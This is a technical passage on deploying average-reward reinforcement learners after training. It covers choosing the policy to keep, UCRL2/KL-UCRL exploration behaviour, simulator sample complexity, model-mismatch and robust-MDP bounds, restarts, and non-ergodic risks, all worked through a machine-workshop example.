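Learning often stops after a while. A workshop that has let UCRL2 run its machine for a few weeks may want to switch learning off and keep one fixed policy for years. From then on, only that policy's gain matters, and the machine that determines it may no longer behave as it did during training.

### Which policy to keep

A regret bound guarantees nothing about the policy in use when learning stops, which is the obvious one to deploy. In the machine example, UCRL2 alternates forever between its two candidate policies, always careful and always fast, because an action's confidence radius keeps growing while the action goes unused.

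By the rough calculation used earlier for UCRL2's regret on the machine, UCRL2 uses the fast policy for 220,000 to 480,000 of the first million steps. If learning stops at a random step in that first million, the policy kept is therefore the fast one with a probability between a fifth and a half. Later returns to the fast policy are rare. Once UCRL2 has recorded 240,000 fast steps, it next chooses fast after about 2 × 10¹² steps, which is 70,000 years at one step per second, and then keeps it for about 480,000 steps. Each later return lasts about twice as long as the previous one.

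A regret bound does say something about a policy drawn at random from all those the learner has used, weighted by how long it used each one. Over an episode of ℓ steps, a policy's expected regret is ℓ times its shortfall in gain, to within the span of its own bias. On the machine that span is at most 5.45, and a million steps contain at most 83 episodes, so

expected shortfall of the drawn policy ≤ (expected regret + 83 × 5.45) / 1,000,000.

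If the regret is 46,000, the shortfall is at most 0.046. The fast policy falls short by 0.095, so the chance of drawing it is at most 49%. Without the rough calculation, the workshop would have to rely on Theorem 2, which limits that chance only after 2.5 billion steps.

When learning ends, it is usually better to drop the optimistic bonus and plan with the plain estimates, because the bonus is there to make the learner collect data and the deployed policy will not learn any further. In the worked episode at step 1,000, UCRL2 selected fast operation, although its estimates already ranked careful operation higher. With so few records, sampling error would reverse that ranking about one time in nine. After a million steps, with more than 100,000 tries of the fast action, the chance of a reversal is negligible.

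### Bad episodes late in a run

Some learners never stop learning, so their users are still affected when they go back to bad policies late in a run. Boone and Gaujal (2025) study this behavior in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*. In a single run of KL-UCRL, they observed periods of suboptimal play that kept getting longer, well after the burn-in. These periods also became rarer, so they do not show up in total regret.

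Boone and Gaujal measure the problem from the moment the learner switches from an optimal policy to one that may use a suboptimal action. (Their exact definition also covers policies that are optimal only from the current state.) The regret of exploration is the expected regret over the T steps after such a switch, considered for later and later switches. They prove that it grows linearly in T for algorithms that end episodes by the doubling rule. A late bad episode is longer than any T fixed in advance, so the learner doesn't correct itself during those T steps. The result covers UCRL2, KL-UCRL, UCRL2B, UCRL3, REGAL, SCAL, EBF and PMEVI-DT, a few of them under slightly modified conditions. It holds in ergodic environments where any learner with sublinear regret and sufficiently rare policy changes must return to exploration infinitely often. The machine is such an environment, by the two-machine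 argument.

Boone and Gaujal remedy this by ending an episode when the count of some action in some state has grown by a factor of 1 + f(t), rather than doubled, where t is the step at which the episode began and f shrinks towards zero. With f(t) = 1/√t, a fast episode that begins at step one million with 130,000 fast steps already counted ends after about 130 more, instead of 130,000.

Replanning this early helps because confidence bounds behave differently for rare and common actions. Each time the learner tries an action, the action's estimate moves up or down at random and its bonus shrinks. If the action has few tries, the drop in the bonus soon outweighs the noise, so the optimistic value falls and the learner abandons the action at the next replanning. If it has very many tries, the noise dominates and the value fluctuates. At step one million, the drop in the bonus on the fast action's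 breakdown estimate exceeds the noise after a few hundred more fast steps, but under the doubling rule the learner doesn't replan for another 130,000.

Boone and Gaujal prove three results for KL-UCRL with the new rule:

- If f shrinks no faster than 1/√t, worst-case regret is still of order DS√(AT log T).
- In a fixed environment, regret is of order log T · log log T, slightly more than before.
- If f shrinks faster than 1/log t, the regret of exploration is of order log T instead of T.

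The limit of 1/√t in the first result keeps the number of policy changes to about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each change can add as much as D to the regret bound, so the total added stays within the √T rate. The machine would use roughly 2,000 policies over a million steps, instead of 83.

Unless the learner already knows which transitions are possible, the second and third results require every action to have a positive chance of leading to every state, which is a much stronger condition than ergodicity. Both results are also asymptotic, although Boone and Gaujal's experiments show smoother regret curves at moderate horizons too.

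The new rule breaks up the bad periods, but the total number of fast steps still grows like log T, so someone who stops the learner at a random moment is about as likely as before to end up with a fast policy. A workshop that keeps the learner running benefits because it no longer goes through half a million fast steps in a row.

Posterior sampling may separate exploration from exploitation more cleanly. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) analyses a version that assigns them to different episodes. If the optimal policy is unique, the expected number of exploitation episodes with a suboptimal policy is finite over an infinite run. A user could then deploy the policy from the latest exploitation episode, knowing that only finitely many such choices would be wrong. But the expected number depends on the unknown environment, so the user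 can't tell whether any wrong choices remain.

### Learning in a simulator

If only the final policy matters, it need not learn on the real machine. The theory of this case assumes a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, credit Zurek and Chen with showing that the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the optimal gain is of order

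SA · span / ε²,

up to logarithms, and that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. A 2024 algorithm by Zurek and Chen needed the span as an input, and their 2025 algorithm does not.

For the machine with ε = 0.095, just small enough to distinguish the careful policy from the fast one, the formula gives about 2,400 samples, or 600 for each action in each state. The formula omits constants, but the figure is realistic here. With 600 samples of each action and known rewards, sampling error reverses the ranking of the two policies about 1% of the time. The fast samples include about 60 breakdowns, but these are simulated, so no real machine needs repair.

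A simulator doesn't necessarily reduce the number of samples. An online learner with regret of order √(span · SAT) brings its average regret below ε after order SA · span/ε² steps, the same rate as with the simulator. But mistakes made in a simulator don't affect the real system, and the simulator guarantee applies to the policy the algorithm returns, so nobody has to choose which policy to keep.

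Traps are harmless in a simulator as well. An operator who doesn't know whether repairs succeed 30% of the time or never can wreck the simulated machine and attempt ten repairs. If all ten fail, a 30% success rate is unlikely, since it would produce ten failures only about 3% of the time. The same test on the real machine could end production for good. But the simulator uses the repair probability its builder put in, so if the builder guessed, the test measures that guess rather than the real machine's repair rate.

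### When the real machine differs

The loss from a wrong model can be bounded in a few lines. Suppose a policy has gain g and bias h in the training environment, with rewards r and transition probabilities p for the actions it takes. In the deployed environment, the rewards and transition probabilities are r′ and p′, and the gain is g′. The Poisson equation for training is

g + h(s) = r(s) + Σ p(s′ | s) h(s′).

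Let μ′(s) be the share of time the policy spends in state s after deployment, and average the equation over states with these weights. In the long run, the average bias of the next state equals the average bias of the present state, provided the next state follows the deployed probabilities p′. Subtracting this equality, and using the fact that g′ is the average of r′, leaves

g − g′ = Σ μ′(s) [ r(s) − r′(s) + Σ ( p(s′ | s) − p′(s′ | s) ) h(s′) ].

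Only differences in bias matter, so h can be shifted until its values lie within half the span of zero. The same step that bounded UCRL2's estimation errors then gives

loss in gain ≤ largest reward error + ½ · span · largest transition error,

where the transition error is the sum of absolute differences in probability.

Suppose the workshop trained on the original machine, where careful operation causes a breakdown with probability 0.01, but the deployed machine is older and the probability is 0.05. The chance of a breakdown rises by 0.04 and the chance of staying in working order falls by the same amount, so the transition error is 0.08. With a span of 5.45, the bound allows a loss of 0.218. The actual gain falls from 0.545 to 0.6 × 0.1/0.15 = 0.40, a loss of 0.145. The bound is higher because it counts the error at every step, whereas the error only matters while the machine is working,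 which is two thirds of the time for the older machine.

Careful operation also now earns less than fast operation, which still earns 0.45. An operator who retrained for reward would switch to fast operation, and breakdowns would rise from about 33,000 to 50,000 per million steps. Under careful operation, the original machine broke down about 9,000 times per million steps.

The bound on the loss doesn't guarantee that the deployed policy is still close to the best one, because another policy may have improved. The optimum can have risen by at most the same expression, with errors measured over all actions. The deployed policy therefore falls short of the new optimum by at most twice that amount. In the example, this bound is 0.436, while the true shortfall is 0.05.

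Accuracy matters most where recovery is slow, because the span multiplies the transition error. For the machine whose repairs succeed one time in a million, a training model that treats careful operation as perfectly safe has a span of 600,000. If careful operation actually causes a breakdown once in a million steps, the bound on the loss is 0.6, the entire gain. The true long-run loss is 0.3, because the machine is broken half the time. To be 95% confident that the breakdown chance is below one in a million, the workshop would need records of three million careful steps without a breakdown.

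### Resets that vanish after training

Resets can also make training differ from deployment. The first section described a machine that someone repairs for free every seven steps, which makes going fast the best policy. During training, the fast policy earns 0.70 per step and the careful policy earns 0.58. In deployment, without the free repairs, the fast policy earns 0.45 and the careful policy earns 0.545. A learner with zero regret in training would therefore deliver the policy that is worse in deployment, and its training reward would exceed its deployed reward by 0.25 per step.

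Assigning a cost to resets avoids part of this problem. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner that travels repeatedly to a goal and may enter dead ends. It can return to the start at any time for a known cost J, which must be at least the expected cost of the best route. The regret bound then has the same form as without dead ends, with J replacing the infinite travel time. This suits a robot that a technician can carry back, as long as J includes the technician's time and the robot isn't damaged. If resets will be available after deployment at the same cost, the training problem matches the deployed one.

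The same paper gives an example in which the score is wrong even though the environment is right. Suppose a delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it waits, 3 for a trip to its goal, and 0 for the step back to the start. Delivering costs 1.5 per step on average and waiting costs 1, so UCRL2, which would minimise the average cost, can settle on a policy that never delivers anything. Its regret would be low by the usual definition, but regret measured against the cost of reaching the goal would grow without limit.

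The paper's own algorithm, UC-SSP, measures the total cost of reaching the goal and also abandons policies that take too long. It uses its optimistic model to calculate a deadline by which the robot should almost certainly have reached the goal under the current policy. If the robot misses the deadline, UC-SSP switches to policies chosen only to reach the goal quickly, whatever the cost. After deployment, a designer could also treat a missed deadline as a sign that the model is wrong.

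### Restarting after a change

An ageing machine may also change while the learner is running it. UCRL2's estimates would then mix old and new records, and a long history would make them slow to adapt. Jaksch and colleagues deal with this by restarting UCRL2 from scratch at fixed times. Suppose the environment changes at most ℓ − 1 times in T steps and its diameter never exceeds D. If UCRL2 restarts at steps i³/ℓ², rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then with probability at least 1 − δ

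regret ≤ 65 · ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · DS √( A log(T/δ) ).

Regret here compares the learner with the best policy for each period between changes.

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. If the learner restarted every n steps, it could lose up to n in each interval that contains a change, or about ℓn in total. Its regret in each of the other T/n intervals would be of order √n, or T/√n in total. The two totals are equal when n = (T/ℓ)^(2/3), and each is then ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3). For the simpler bandit problem, Jaksch and colleagues cite bounds of order √(ℓT log T), which grow more slowly with T.

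For a machine that changes once, with δ = 0.05, the bound stays above T for about 2 × 10¹² steps, compared with 18 million when nothing changes. Restarts also make the algorithm perform worse over realistic periods. The first million steps would include about 158 restarts, and the longest interval would last about 19,000 steps. That is too short for UCRL2 to collect the roughly 10,000 fast steps it needs before its optimistic estimate of the breakdown probability rises above zero. It would run the machine fast for all but a few hundred careful steps per interval. If the machine then aged as in the example above, fast operation would become the right policy, but UCRL2 would be following it only by accident.

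Each restart discards everything the learner knew, including which actions are dangerous, so the learner repeats the harmful exploration. Setting the restart schedule also requires knowing a limit on the number of changes in advance. If the changes respond to the learner, restarting may not help. Jaksch and colleagues cite a result by Yu and co-authors that an opponent who chooses the rewards based on the learner's history can force regret to grow in proportion to T.

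### Planning for the worst nearby machine

A workshop that can't keep learning after deployment can choose a policy that tolerates some error in the model. Yang and colleagues study this approach for average reward. Each action's true transition probabilities may differ from the simulated ones by up to σ in total variation (half the sum of absolute differences). A policy's robust gain is its gain in the worst environment within these limits. They aim to find a policy whose robust gain is within ε of the highest possible.

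On the original machine with σ = 0.04 for every action, the worst case for the careful policy has a breakdown chance of 0.05 and a repair chance of 0.06. Its robust gain is 0.6 × 0.06/0.11 = 0.327. For the fast policy, the worst breakdown chance is 0.14 and the robust gain is 0.27, so the careful policy is still better. Yang and colleagues prove that the best robust gain falls below the ordinary optimum by at most σ times the span. Here the difference is 0.545 − 0.327 = 0.218, which equals that limit because the error in every transition probability is in the harmful direction.

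The number of simulator samples depends on how ε compares with this limit. Write H for the span of the ordinary optimal bias and H_σ for the span of its robust counterpart. Up to logarithms and constants, the necessary and sufficient number is

- SA · min{H, H_σ} / ε², if ε is larger than about σH,
- SA · ( min{H, H_σ} + σH_σ² ) / ε², if ε is smaller.

When ε is large, the learner can either ignore the model error or plan robustly, in which case it gains only through a smaller span. It has to work out which errors would do the most harm when ε is small, and this adds the squared term. Earlier methods needed samples in proportion to the square of a robust span for any ε.

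On the machine, both spans are 5.45, so the squared term is 0.04 × 29.8 = 1.2. If the constants are similar, finding a robust policy to within 0.01 takes about a fifth more samples than finding an ordinary one. With spans of 100, it would take five times as many.

The hard part is choosing σ, which the theorem takes as given. Suppose the engineer believes that only the careful mode is uncertain and sets the other limits to zero. The careful policy then has a robust gain of 0.40 and the fast policy 0.45, so the robust choice is to run the machine fast. If the model was right, that choice loses 0.095 a step and causes at least 50% more breakdowns than careful operation would in its worst case. This kind of robustness protects the gain but doesn't limit harm that the reward leaves out.

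A σ that is too large is no safer. When σ is 0.1 or more, the set includes machines that can never be repaired, which violates Yang and colleagues' assumption that, in every environment in the set, each policy ends up in the same group of states wherever it starts. When every policy eventually earns nothing in the worst case, the worst case also can't be used to choose between them.

### When the average describes no single run

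All of these results concern a policy's gain, which is a long-run average. In an ergodic environment, every run approaches that average, but this can take longer than the deployment. In the earlier example, where the machine's breakdowns and repairs each have a one-in-a-million chance per step, the gain under careful operation is 0.3. If a hundred such workshops start with a working machine and run for 10,000 steps, about 99 earn 0.6 at every step. The other has a breakdown and almost certainly earns nothing afterwards. A workshop averages close to 0.3 per step only if its machine breaks down near the middle of the run.

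When a failure is permanent, the two averages stay different. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, and on average one trip in a hundred ends with a passer-by wrecking the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points compared with 80, but a robot that always takes it will eventually be destroyed.

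The safe route's expected total first exceeds the direct route's at the 23rd trip, when it reaches 1,840 points. By then, 79% of the robots on the direct route are still intact, with 2,070 points each, and the other 21% have been lost. Two choices with nearly the same average can therefore have very different outcomes, and an owner with only one robot may care more about the 21% chance of losing it than about the average.

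In the coin-toss game from the first section, looking further ahead makes the problem worse. After 100 rounds, a player who bets everything each round has an average wealth of 131 times the initial amount, but a typical run, with 50 wins and 50 losses, leaves only half a per cent of the initial amount. Betting a quarter of one's wealth each round gives the fastest long-run growth, and the typical player ends up with 1.9 times the initial amount. Baumann and colleagues point out that average-reward learning would still bet everything, because it takes the expectation over runs before averaging over time. They also report that PPO learned a less extreme policy but still lost money.

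Baumann and colleagues review three remedies. The first uses data to learn a transformation of the returns, then trains the agent on the changes in the transformed returns. The second adds to the objective an estimate of the growth rate along a single run. The third makes the agent face the same decision many times within one training episode, so that it experiences the compounding. Agents trained with the first two remedies learned winning policies in the coin-toss game, and those trained with the third did better than under standard training. So far, researchers have tried these remedies only in simple environments such as cart-pole and lunar lander.

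The regret theorems don't cover this game because they require finitely many states and bounded rewards, and wealth meets neither condition. Capping wealth at some large amount would give a valid regret bound, but policies that ruin most players before anyone reaches the cap could still score well on the benchmark.
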